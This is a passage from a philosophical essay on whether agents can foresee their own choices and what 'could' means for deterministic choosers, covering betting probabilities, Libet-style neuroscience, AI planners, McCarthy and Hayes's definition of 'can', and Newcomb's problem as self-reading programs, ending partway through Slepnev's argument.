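He objects to Levi's argument on different grounds. Someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, if the walker pays 10 for a bet that pays 10 if she goes right, she gains nothing from it by going right and loses 10 by going left, so she should refuse it if she has any doubt about which way she will go. Levi answers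 that she can have no such doubt, because "buy the bet and go right" is a single option under her control.

Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can measure the walker's probability with an ordinary bet if she chooses the bet and the path together. But he concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates, which seems the better conclusion. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve choosing. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If falling asleep would win him a million dollars, he would be much less confident, because he would expect to be pounding his pillow at 5 a.m. The bet would change his probability, but he had one before anybody offered him the bet. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, conclude more generally that a degree of belief cannot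 be a betting rate, since a bet may interfere with what it is about.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would not interfere. The walker promises to buy or sell a bet on her going right, without knowing which the other party will demand. She would profit by going right if she buys and by going left if she sells, so the promise gives her no reason to favour either path. Suppose her probability for going right is 0.9 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 9, buying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 to her, and so is selling. At a price of 8, buying is worth 1 but selling is worth −1. If she judges the promise by the worse of its two sides, she will agree only at a price of 9, which reveals her probability of 0.9. Rabinowicz admits that the test would hardly ever work in practice, since any hint about whether she will buy or sell would give her a reason to prefer one path.

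Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no use does not depend on betting. James Joyce, a decision theorist who rejects the strong thesis, accepts part of this claim. He agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But a probability can be useful without being a reason to act. Rabinowicz points out that an agent can save time by giving less thought to an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose.

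Hájek also mentions a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man must choose which of two cities to be in tomorrow, knowing that Death has very probably foreseen his choice and will be waiting there. The more he inclines towards Damascus, the more likely Death is to be there, and the more attractive the other city becomes. If he then inclines towards the other city, the reverse happens. It is hard to describe his trouble without saying that he is estimating what he will do. Hájek adds that in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory, deliberating largely consists of revising such estimates until one option has a probability of nearly 1.

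Hájek thinks that everyday deliberation supports the same conclusion. Someone weighing job offers from two universities learns that one dean has raised the salary by $10,000. She would naturally think she is now more likely to accept that offer, even though she is still deliberating. The strong thesis also restricts beliefs about other people. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he cannot have a probability for her worrying, because it would give him one for his choice. Spohn had accepted this kind of consequence from the start.

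### Price's defence

Huw Price, a philosopher who defends the strong thesis, argued that from the agent's own point of view there is no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek thinks she has more evidence than onlookers do. The walker can remember what she did at other forks, and she may notice a slight inclination to the right that no onlooker can detect. He therefore finds it odd to say that onlookers can estimate what she will do but she cannot.

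Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that her extra knowledge is what unsettles her estimate. They compare her to a detective who was 75% confident at breakfast that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch and is still weighing it. It would be misleading to report that the detective is 75% confident, and she doesn't yet have a new figure. Similarly, a satnav that is recalculating may still have the old route stored, but the driver should wait for the new one.

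*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), a companion paper by the same two philosophers, explains what is special about deliberation. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining now, you look at the weather rather than examine your mind. Likewise, if someone asks the walker, while she is still deciding, which way she will go, she thinks about the paths and answers the question about herself by deciding which one to take.

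Joyce's view is closer to this than it first appears. He thinks that a deliberating agent does have beliefs about what she will decide, and that they grow stronger as one option comes to look better. Deliberation normally ends when she is certain. Because these beliefs make themselves true, she can legitimately ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think that this dispute is largely about words, since others would say that her intention grows stronger and the belief comes afterwards. They also note that one could easily make the strong thesis false by choosing a suitable definition of an agent's probabilities. Suppose a phone assistant estimates its owner's choices from her shopping history and restaurant bookings. If we count the phone's estimates as hers, she has probabilities for all her options.

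### Deciding what one is already certain to do

Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that an agent can be certain of what she will choose and still make the choice, because predicting and deciding answer different questions and rest on different reasons. A player who predicts that she will lose a match has evidence that her opponent is better, while a player who decides to lose has reasons for losing. Even if the first player becomes certain that she will lose, she has not thereby decided to lose.

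In Hieronymi's example, you pay neuroscientists to ensure that you will decide to go for a walk every morning at 7.30. One morning you notice the dreary weather and the warm coffee and decide to stay on the couch, though you remain confident that the scientists will somehow change your mind. As 7.30 comes round, you think "eh, fine" and decide to go. It seems you can make that decision without first losing confidence in the scientists. Hieronymi also describes a woman who is sure she will adopt a child because her best friend, whose judgement she trusts, is sure of it. She does not yet see the reasons that will persuade her, so she still has a decision to make.

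An opponent could object that nobody trusts a friend completely. Still, it would be strange if a person could decide to adopt when 99% sure but not when completely sure.

Hieronymi contrasts these cases with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever the patient does. Deliberating about whether to fall ill would be unreasonable, even though the outcome is uncertain. In the adoption case, there is good reason to deliberate about a certain outcome because it depends on the decision. If this is right, the weak thesis is false and Pereboom's openness condition is too strong. The walker instead needs to believe that her decision makes a difference, which is close to his condition of deliberative efficacy.

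Some predictions can still do harm. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses a would-be marathon runner who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Another runner would certainly keep up her training, but places in her race are drawn by lottery and she has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But if the first runner treats her resolve as a matter of chance, she is treating something that is up to her as if it were not, and may bring about her own failure. Vavova does not conclude that she should ignore the odds. A long-time smoker who knows how hard it is to quit can arrange support and avoid making the attempt in a stressful month.

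### Programs that defeat prediction

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that if an agent is free to choose, nobody, including an outside observer, can always predict what she will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she does not choose at random.

A very simple machine can defeat a predictor in this way. Suppose the machine stands at the fork, and a predictor has to display a prediction on a screen before the machine moves. The machine reads the screen and takes the other path. Every displayed prediction will be false, even though the machine is completely deterministic, because its choice depends on the prediction.

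The forum post *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* applies the same trick to self-prediction, though its author no longer endorsed the post when publishing it. Suppose someone had written a routine that could correctly foretell the output of any program that makes decisions. We could then write a program that works as follows:

1. Use the routine to find out what this very program will choose.
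2. If the answer is "left", choose right. Otherwise, choose left.

The routine gets this program wrong, so no routine can get every program right. This is called a diagonal argument. The post suggests that "could" is how this ignorance feels to the agent.

In 1936 Alan Turing used a similar argument on what became known as the halting problem. He proved that no general method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish running. Rice's theorem extends this result to any question about what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One such question is whether a program ever chooses left.

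These theorems are about methods that have to work for every program, so they don't establish how hard it is to predict a particular one. If a program compares 3 with 5 and takes the path with the larger number, anyone who reads it can see that it will go right. A commenter on the post makes this point and adds that people can prove all sorts of things about many specific programs. The halting problem also doesn't arise for an agent that always decides within ten seconds, since an outsider with an exact copy can run it and wait. Even the contrary machine is easy to predict if the predictor keeps her prediction to herself, because she can read the screen and expect the opposite.

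Nor do the theorems prevent an agent from finding out its own choice. A program can work out which option is best and then simply take that option. But in doing so it has carried out the whole procedure by which it decides, so it hasn't learned the answer early. Hieronymi sees something similar in people. If the walker tries to predict her choice by going over the reasons that she expects to find convincing, she is likely to end up making the choice. This is why Hieronymi relies on examples in which the prediction comes from somebody else. (Some designers deliberately make programs contrary, so that they cannot prove in advance what they will do.)

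### What a decision closes

Suppose the walker has decided to go right but has not yet set off. She now knows what she will do, and she is less ready to reconsider. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that to intend something is to be committed to it. Someone with an intention treats the matter as settled, does not reopen it without some reason, and makes further plans around it. The walker, for example, may already be wondering where along the right-hand path to have lunch.

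But she still has the chance to go left. The left path is clear, and she would take it if she changed her mind. She loses that chance only when she acts. She may be able to turn back after a few steps, but she can no longer make it true that she went left when she first reached the fork.

If she notices dark clouds over the right-hand path before setting off, she may start comparing the paths again, giving up her commitment at least for the moment. Reconsidering means that she again doesn't know which way she will go and is ready to consider both paths, but it could not bring back a chance she had already used up.

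An agent does not always learn what she will do at the same time as she commits to doing it. The woman who trusts her friend knows that she will adopt a child before she commits to it. The marathon runner can commit to training while far from sure that she will keep it up.

It is also easy to confuse becoming certain of what one will do with losing the chance to do something else, and Hájek thinks Levi's argument involves a confusion like this. Levi counts an option as available only if the agent's beliefs leave open that she will take it. In that sense, white wine stops being available to a diner once she is certain she will order red, even though she is still able to order white. Similarly, deciding to go right did not take away the ability that the walker later claims at the flood.

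### When the closing happens

All this assumes that the walker decides at a particular moment and knows when that moment is. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to cast doubt on this. They asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movement. On average, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain begins such actions unconsciously, though he thought people could still veto them.

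In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a much longer lead. They scanned the brains of 14 people who pressed a left or a right button whenever they liked. A letter on a screen changed every half second, and the participants reported which letter was showing when they decided. A computer could use patterns of activity near the front of the brain to predict their choice of button up to seven seconds before the reported decision. The scanner detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain activity, so the researchers put the true lead at up to ten seconds.

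However, the predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska predicted choices in similar tasks about as accurately without a scanner, using only each person's previous choices. People are bad at choosing at random, so the early brain activity may reflect a habit or a leaning rather than a decision already made. In 2013, Soon's team found comparable accuracy about four seconds ahead when people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers.

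Recordings from individual neurons have allowed more accurate predictions over shorter times. In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues used electrodes that surgeons had implanted in patients with epilepsy. They could predict an approaching decision to move from the activity of 256 neurons, with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the moment when patients said they felt the urge.

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of Libet's result. Brain activity drifts up and down at random. They suggested that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when this activity happens to cross a threshold. Researchers see the readiness potential by averaging many recordings, lined up at the moment of movement. Since every recording ends with activity near the threshold, the average shows a steady rise towards it, even if the person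 had not yet decided to move when the rise began. On this account, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement.

The team tested this by interrupting the task with clicks and asking people to move as fast as they could when they heard one. The quickest responses tended to follow activity that had already drifted in the direction of the readiness potential. The model predicts this because such activity was already closer to the threshold for movement.

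It is also unclear how much these experiments show about deliberation, since the participants had no reason to prefer one button or one moment to another. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with choices that mattered, in which people decided which of two charities would receive $1,000. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the others.

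In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late a person can cancel a movement. Participants tried to press a pedal while a light was green, and a computer turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. They could still cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun. If the light changed later, they started to move anyway. At least in this task, people could still do otherwise after a readiness potential had appeared, in the sense that they did stop when they had a reason to.

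## How can a deterministic choosing procedure have several actions it "could" take?

A program that takes whichever path has the larger number is easy to predict, but it still has to look up the number for going left. Several writers on artificial intelligence think that "I could go left" describes this kind of step in a choosing procedure, which a deterministic procedure can carry out just as a nondeterministic one can.

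### A search at the fork

Some of the first artificial intelligence programs were planners. A programmer gave the planner a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that each turn one state into another, and the planner searched for a series of actions that led from the start to the goal. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky bases his account of "could" on a simple kind of search called forward chaining. The planner keeps a growing collection of states that it has found a way to reach from the start, and it labels them "reachable". If an action leads from a reachable state to another state, that state is reachable too. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and the way from there to Berkeley, also knows a way from San Jose to Berkeley.

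Suppose a robot takes the walker's place at the fork. It has two actions, "go left" and "go right". According to its model of the area, the left path leads to a meadow worth 3 and the right path leads to a river bank worth 5. There is also an island worth 9, but the only way there is by boat, and the robot has no boat. Its program works as follows:

1. It marks "at the fork" as reachable, because the robot is already there.
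2. It marks both actions as reachable, without checking which one it is going to take.
3. It marks the places that these actions lead to and writes the action beside each place. The meadow gets a mark and the note "go left", and the river bank gets a mark and the note "go right".
4. It looks for places that its actions lead to from there. The island gets no mark, because none of the robot's actions puts it in a boat.
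5. It ranks the marked places by value, with the river bank first and the meadow second.
6. It reads the note beside the river bank and outputs "go right".

After step 3, the robot's memory contains a mark beside "meadow" and the note "go left". This is the robot's version of "I could go left". Fixed rules produce every step, but an engineer could still find this record in the memory. The robot would like the island best, yet the island has no mark, so the marks don't just record what the robot wants.

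The program can't leave out the left path to save time, because it has no answer until it has compared the two values. Someone could write a shorter program that always outputs "go right", but somebody would have to make the comparison beforehand, and the program would still go right on a day when the river bank was worth only 1.

A clever search can skip many alternatives at once. In Yudkowsky's example, the aim is to cover at least one of three boards with dominoes. If you colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, every domino covers one square of each colour. Only the third board has equal numbers of grey and yellow squares, so the search can skip every arrangement of dominoes on the other two. A planner therefore also needs a label for states it has ruled out.

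Yudkowsky thinks this other label explains why determinism seems to threaten free will. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they think all their actions except one are impossible, as if someone had ruled out the others in the middle of their search. This clashes with their sense that they could take any of them. But a planner can't work out from determinism alone which actions to rule out, so determinism is no reason to rule out any of them before comparing them.

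### Possibility on the map

Yudkowsky suggests that human brains run an instinctive planning procedure like this one, and that "I could" is how the reachable label feels from the inside. He uses this to explain the man at the edge of the cliff, who could jump although it is impossible that he will. The man's brain marks stepping forward as reachable because it is one of the basic actions from which the search has to start, but it always ranks the fall last. Yudkowsky admits that it sounds odd to say the man could jump when he is certain not to, and warns that anyone who uses "could" this way must do so consistently.

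Yudkowsky compares possibility with probability. If a coin has landed under someone's hand, it is already heads or tails, and the 50% chance of heads describes the uncertainty of a person who has not looked. Treating the 50% as a property of the coin is a mistake. He thinks people make the same mistake about possibility, which he says is in "your map, not directly in the territory". He makes this point with his example of the three apples, where he asks how the particles on the table would differ depending on whether there could have been four.

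One commenter on the post answered that the second table might be wired to a detonator that would set off 10 kg of explosive if anyone added more weight. A physical object would then be the reason there could not be four apples on that table. The commenter adds that this is true only if we exclude cases in which someone has disabled the detonator, so the speaker still has to decide what to hold fixed. But the example shows that Yudkowsky's slogan is incomplete, because the reachable label is part of a map and maps can be wrong. If the robot doesn't know that someone has locked a gate on the left path, it will mark the meadow as reachable, and the locked gate will make that label wrong.

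The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a related problem in the comments. People would agree that they could jump off a cliff in a clown suit, even if the idea had never occurred to them. If "could" depends on what a search has marked, then they could not do this until somebody mentioned it. Aaronson also asked whether a slow program that examines everything would have more choices than an efficient one that skips most of them. He suggested that Yudkowsky instead define possibility by the whole space of states to search.

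### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Patrick Hayes had already developed a definition of "can" that did not depend on how anyone searches. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), they wanted to design programs that decide what to do by reasoning about what they can do. Such a program would need an exact sense of "can" that allowed it to have alternatives while still being a deterministic machine.

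"Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" models the world as a collection of simple machines that send each other signals at every tick of a clock. To find out what one machine can do, you disconnect its output wires and imagine sending any signals down them. The machine can bring about a result if some series of signals on those wires would bring it about, regardless of what is going on inside the machine.

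In their example, a counter starts at 0, and at each tick it adds the signal from machine A and twice the signal from machine B. Machine A sends 2 at the first tick and 1 at every tick after that, while machine B always sends 0. The counter therefore reads 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, never 1. But machine A *can* make it read 1, because a signal of 1 on A's wire at the first tick would bring the counter to 1. Machine B can't, because A sends 2 at the first tick and signals are never negative, so the counter goes to at least 2 whatever B sends. McCarthy (2000), which opens with the quotation "I can, but I won't", returns to this example.

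Which actions an agent could take depends on where you imagine cutting the connection between the part that chooses and the rest of the system. McCarthy and Hayes first imagine the cut at a man's joints. He can then jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over. If the cut is further in, where nerve signals reach his muscles, he can no longer jump over a building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If the cut is at an imaginary "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he does not know it, though he could dial the same digits if someone read them out to him.

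McCarthy and Hayes point out that if you kept narrowing the sense of "can" until people could do only what they actually do, the word would be superfluous. They do not think there is a single best sense, since people use several and sometimes combine two in one sentence. This fits Kratzer's view that speakers fill in what they are holding fixed. A determinist who says that the walker couldn't have gone left is holding every connection fixed, including the ones that carry her decision.

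McCarthy thinks that people who worry about determinism often overlook the choices that matter in practice. He remarks that East Germany denied its citizens choices, though it did not deny them the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

He also distinguishes between having choices and knowing about them. A chess player may know from reading the newspaper that he can give checkmate in three moves, without having worked out how. He may also be able to give checkmate without knowing it. The reachable label is part of what the robot knows about its choices, whereas McCarthy and Hayes define which choices it has. This answers Aaronson's question about efficient programs, because a faster search may consider fewer actions but doesn't change what would happen if the robot's motors received a different signal.

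McCarthy and Hayes apply the same method to the past. To find out whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it yesterday, you imagine cutting the nerves where they leave the person's head and sending in the signals for striking the match. Whether it lights depends on such things as whether it was wet. They think a program needs sentences about what would have happened to learn from its mistakes. A robot that went right and found a flood could work out that going left would have been better, and change how it estimates the value of river banks.

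*Solution to the free will homework problem*, a post by members of a local discussion group, describes another way to answer "yes" to a question like "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast?" A person searches for a history that branches off from the real one and ends with a different breakfast. This history must fit everything she knows, except what she knows only because the alternative didn't happen. She doesn't know exactly how she makes decisions, so she easily finds one. The group saw that this is less straightforward for the question "Could you have burned all that money instead of spending it?" She may be sure that she would never do that, however little she knows about how she decides. With McCarthy and Hayes's method, the answer is still "yes", because her hands would have burned the money if her brain had sent the right signals.

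### Choosing in two steps

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, described the simplest procedure that he was willing to call free will. One part of it works out the available actions and their consequences, and another part decides which action is preferable and does it. He wrote this in a logical notation in which Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the agent does action a in situation s. For a choice between two actions, the rule for choosing is:

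Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

His example is "greedy John", who always prefers the situation in which he is richer. One action would leave John with $2 million and the other with $1 million. The statements about these results do not determine which action he takes, so by themselves they describe a world with two branches. Together with the rule for choosing and John's preference for wealth, they imply that he takes the $2 million. The deterministic procedure uses this branching description of the world to choose an action.

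These results are also rough sketches rather than complete descriptions of possible worlds. The walker, for example, can imagine the left path without deciding where every leaf would be. The agent therefore does not need to imagine in detail how its own brain would have come to make the other choice.

In practice, people throw out obviously bad actions before comparing the rest. McCarthy suggests that this explains a familiar way of talking. If you mention an action that someone has thrown out, they may answer, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't", and explain why. The speaker seems to be saying "could" because the action was on the full list and "can't" because it isn't on the shorter one.

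### Drescher's reply to the fatalist

The computer scientist Gary Drescher calls such a system a choice machine. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagines a virtual world in which a program fixes everything that will ever happen. An agent in this world can move right, where there is some fruit, or left, where there is a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case and moves right. It was never going to move left, but it avoids the cliff *because* it worked out what would happen if it did.

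Drescher argues that an agent really chooses even if the outcome was already fixed, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was already fixed. Clark's *Good and Real*, a review of Drescher's book of the same name, quotes a similar comparison with a motor, which really exerts force even if everything it will do is already settled.

These comparisons show that something happens in the agent that doesn't happen in a falling rock. They won't persuade someone who thinks a choice must be something that could have turned out differently, because nobody thinks addition has to meet that requirement. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that he could just as legitimately point to the same process and say it was *not* a choice.

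Drescher argues that "inalterability does not imply futility", against the fatalist who says there is no point in doing one thing rather than another because nobody can change what is going to happen. His argument holds whatever we call the process by which an agent decides. Suppose we put two agents in his virtual world, one that works out the consequences of its actions and a fatalist that moves without considering them. Neither can change its future, but the first will get the fruit and the second may well walk off the cliff. The outcome depends on what each agent does, which depends on how it decides.

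If the agent in the virtual world stopped working out consequences, it would often end up somewhere else, so its reasoning affects what it does. The commenter who complained about the word "choice" also compared people in a deterministic world to a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is really playing itself. That comparison doesn't fit the agent, because nothing the child does affects the character on the screen.

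It may still seem contradictory to tell someone that her decision is already fixed and then urge her to think carefully. There is no contradiction if the advice can be one of the causes of her decision. A person who hears it may think for longer and choose better as a result, and determinism doesn't rule this out. (Drescher also argues that agents have a choice about some things they cannot cause, including certain facts about the past, which is much more controversial.)

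All this requires the agent to work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not take. Drescher says that we still need a convincing theory of this "would", and that he is only describing some answers such a theory should give.

### What makes a list of actions useful?

Anna Salamon, who has written about the same puzzle, gives the name "could/would/should algorithm" to any procedure that has

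- a list of actions, which it labels as things it "could" do,
- a number for each action, which it labels as the payoff it "would" get, and
- a rule that makes it take the action with the highest number.

The puzzle is that this definition allows the list to contain anything at all. Suppose the robot at the fork gets 0 if it stays where it is. Each of these lists would give it a could/would/should algorithm:

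| The robot's list | Its choice | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| left 3, right 5 | right | 5 |
| left 7, right 5 | left | 3 |
| left 3, right 5, fly to the island 9 | fly to the island | 0, because it stays at the fork |
| left 3 | left | 3 |

The top list is clearly the best, but it is not obvious why. It is still better than the others in a deterministic world, where only one thing might really happen. So it can't be best because it lists the robot's real options, as many people would say, if those are the things that might really happen at that moment. The number for going left is also puzzling. It is supposed to be what the robot would get if it went left, but if the robot's program is certain to output "right", going left seems impossible. Even so, the robot should not answer that the laws of physics would break down if it went left.

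To apply McCarthy and Hayes's definition, an engineer could build several copies of the robot, disconnect the program from the motors and send the motors a signal herself. If she sends "left", the copy ends up in the meadow, and if she sends "right", it ends up on the river bank. The first list matches what she would find. The second gives the wrong payoff for going left. The third includes something that no signal would achieve, and the last leaves out a signal that would have led to a better result. The robot needs a list that matches these results, because it will then choose well even if the values of the places change.

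This also gives an ordinary answer to the question about going left. The engineer replaces the program's output and watches what happens next, without asking how the program could have produced a different output.

Her test works because nothing else at the fork depends on the robot's program. If somebody had read the program in advance and put a prize or a trap in the meadow depending on what it would choose, replacing the signal would give a misleading result. Programs that have access to their own code raise another difficulty, since they may be able to prove that they will not take one of the actions on their list.

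### Does "reachable" already mean "possible"?

Yudkowsky had challenged his readers to explain "could" without using words like "can", "able" or "possible". The commenter Joseph Knecht objected that Yudkowsky broke this rule himself by using "reachable", which means "able to be reached".

Yudkowsky replied that the name of the label is unimportant, and that we could call it "fizzbin". The program labels all its actions fizzbin, then gives the same label to whatever reliably follows from something labeled fizzbin. If the goal gets the label, the program outputs the actions that led to it. Nothing in these instructions mentions possibility. He compared this with explaining numbers by describing a shepherd who uses a bucket of pebbles to keep track of his sheep. The shepherd follows a rule for adding and removing pebbles as sheep leave and return, and checks whether the bucket is empty. We can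 describe this without using the word "number".

Knecht objected that the program still divides states into those it is possible to label fizzbin and those it is not, so the explanation still relies on possibility. Another commenter answered that there are only the states the program labels and the ones it doesn't. This seems right, since we can describe everything a deterministic program does without saying what it *could* have labelled.

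However, Knecht's objection has more force if we ask what makes the labels correct. The instructions start from a given list of actions, so a program with "fly to the island" on its list would label the island fizzbin. They also rely on the program's knowledge of what would follow from each action, including actions it won't take. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the program has to set one part of its model to a chosen value and work out what would happen to the rest. So his account explains how a machine without any concept of possibility can treat some things as possible. To explain when it is *right* to do so, we also need to know what would happen if its output were different.

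Relying on this isn't circular, because whether a signal of 1 would make McCarthy and Hayes's counter read 1 is a question of arithmetic. But it does make "could" depend on "would", and some philosophers will ask why the behavior of the altered system, with its output disconnected, is relevant to what the original one can do. Knecht similarly asked what the difference is, if determinism is true, between "I could do this if I wanted" and "I could do this if 1 = 2". Yudkowsky answered that it is obvious at once that 1 is not 2, whereas an agent does not know which of its decisions is the real one until it has made it. He said this was the only difference, which concedes more than he needed to. We can work out where the robot will end up if its motors receive the signal "left", and there is nothing similar to work out for 1 = 2.

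### Can a pebble weigh alternatives?

If a deterministic robot can have alternatives, it may seem that anything can. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that someone who had just learned how planets move could still insist that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to". He thought this only meant that Mars would be somewhere else if Mars were different. Similarly, we could correctly predict that a pebble on a hillside will roll down by saying that it considers rolling up, down and sideways, ranks these options by height and picks the lowest.

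McCarthy and Hayes's definition does not exclude the pebble. Machine A has alternatives under their definition, but it does not consider them, since it only sends 2 and then 1. McCarthy concludes that what something can do depends on its surroundings and not on its internal structure. This is a useful sense of "can", but a deliberating agent must mean more than this when it says "I could".

The natural reply is that the alternatives have to be physically represented inside the system. The robot's memory contains an entry for the meadow and an entry for the river bank. If an engineer changed the meadow's value from 3 to 7, the robot would go left. The pebble's three alternatives exist only in our description of it. Nothing inside the pebble represents rolling uphill, so nobody could make it roll uphill by changing a stored value.

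McCarthy likewise says that free will in his sense depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour. A program for noughts and crosses can look ahead and compare its possible moves. Another program could play exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table prepared in advance. Only the first has simple free will.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system is predicting the results of its possible actions or just following a learned rule. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to push a prize off the left or right side of a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. With a single baffle, the ape might just learn a rule about which way to push. But if it practised on 32 arrangements and then succeeded on the other 32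 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that it was predicting where the prize would go.

The pebble doesn't represent alternatives just because we could use a complicated enough dictionary to match the vibrations of its molecules to the steps of a chess program. We would have to run the chess program ourselves to write the dictionary, and we would need to add new entries for every further step. The alternatives would come from the dictionary rather than the pebble, and the dictionary wouldn't help us predict anything about the pebble.

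McCarthy and Hayes discuss a similar worry about how to divide the world into parts. They imagine a Martian who looks at a room full of people and treats all the heads as one machine and all the bodies as another. A second Martian, who treats each person as a machine, can point out that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with each other but not with their bodies. McCarthy and Hayes also argue mathematically that very few systems can be divided into parts that exchange only a few signals, so a system that can be divided this way is unlikely to have a second, quite different division of the same kind. If they are right, counting the robot as a chooser and the pebble as part of a hillside is not just a matter of taste.

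The reply therefore deals with pebbles and planets, but it does not draw a sharp boundary. A frog that flicks its tongue at one of two flies may be comparing them or simply reacting. McCarthy suspected it was reacting, but said he would change his mind if physiologists showed that the frog imagined the taste of each fly before choosing.

The same uncertainty arises for people, who do many things without comparing alternatives. McCarthy notes that the purpose of training is often to replace comparison with an automatic reaction. If the walker had taken the right path every day for years, she might turn right without thinking of the left path. Nothing in her head would then have marked the left path as reachable that morning. But if someone asked her at the flood, she would still say she could have gone left, and by McCarthy and Hayes's definition she would be correct.

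## How can a program that knows its own code consider actions it will not take?

The robot at the fork compared two paths without knowing anything about its own program. Suppose we give it a complete copy of its code. The code always produces the same output from the same inputs, and that output follows logically from the two. If the output is "go right", then "if I went left" supposes something as impossible as 7 × 8 being 57. Knecht's comparison with "if 1 = 2" therefore fits a robot reasoning about what its own code will do, although it seemed wrong when an engineer could simply send the motors a different signal.

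"If this code returned 'go left', the robot would reach the meadow" is a logical counterfactual, meaning its "if" part contradicts logic or mathematics. Philosophers also call such statements counterpossibles. We can describe a world with different laws of nature, such as weaker gravity, without contradicting ourselves, but a full description of a world in which the robot's code returns "go left" would contain a contradiction.

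*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, introduces the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it, so he can consider what the screen would show after each button he might press. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve, and her choice is a fact about that world. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the others.

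### Newcomb's problem as two programs

We could treat the robot like Alexei, by ignoring where its output comes from and asking what would happen if we replaced that output. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, shows why some researchers are not satisfied with this approach. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both.

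If we replace the agent's output after the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so many decision theorists conclude that the agent should take both. An agent that reasons this way will find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000, while an agent that takes only the opaque box will leave with $1,000,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that a method that does badly in such cases has not identified the best action.

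In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev turned Newcomb's problem into a pair of short programs in a forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. One program, agent(), returns 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. The other, world(), calculates how much money the agent gets:

1. Put $1,000 in the clear box.
2. Run agent(). If the answer is 2, leave the opaque box empty. Otherwise, put $1,000,000 in it.
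3. Run agent() again. If the answer is 2, pay out what is in both boxes. Otherwise, pay out only what is in the opaque box.

The prediction cannot be wrong, because the same program supplies the prediction and the choice. Nothing is random, and agent() can read the code of both programs, including its own. It works as follows:

1. Go through every proof up to a certain length, and keep those that prove a statement of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U". Here A is an action, U is an amount of money, and "==" means "equals".
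2. Find the largest U among these statements.
3. Return the A that goes with it.

Two such statements are easy to prove. If agent() returns 1, the opaque box is full and world() pays $1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the opaque box is empty and world() pays $1,000. Each proof only requires replacing both calls to agent() in world() with the return value, without examining how agent() computes it. Since $1,000,000 is the larger amount, agent() returns 1.

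### Why the agent finds no contradiction

In the logic that the program uses, an implication is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Because agent() returns 1, every implication whose "if" part is agent()==2 is true. So agent()==2 implies that world() returns 1,000, but it also implies that world() returns 0, or a trillion. It may seem that the agent could find a proof of the implication about a trillion dollars and take both boxes to get the money.

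Slepnev explains why this can't happen:

1. Suppose the search finds a proof that agent()==2 implies world()==1,000,000,000,000.
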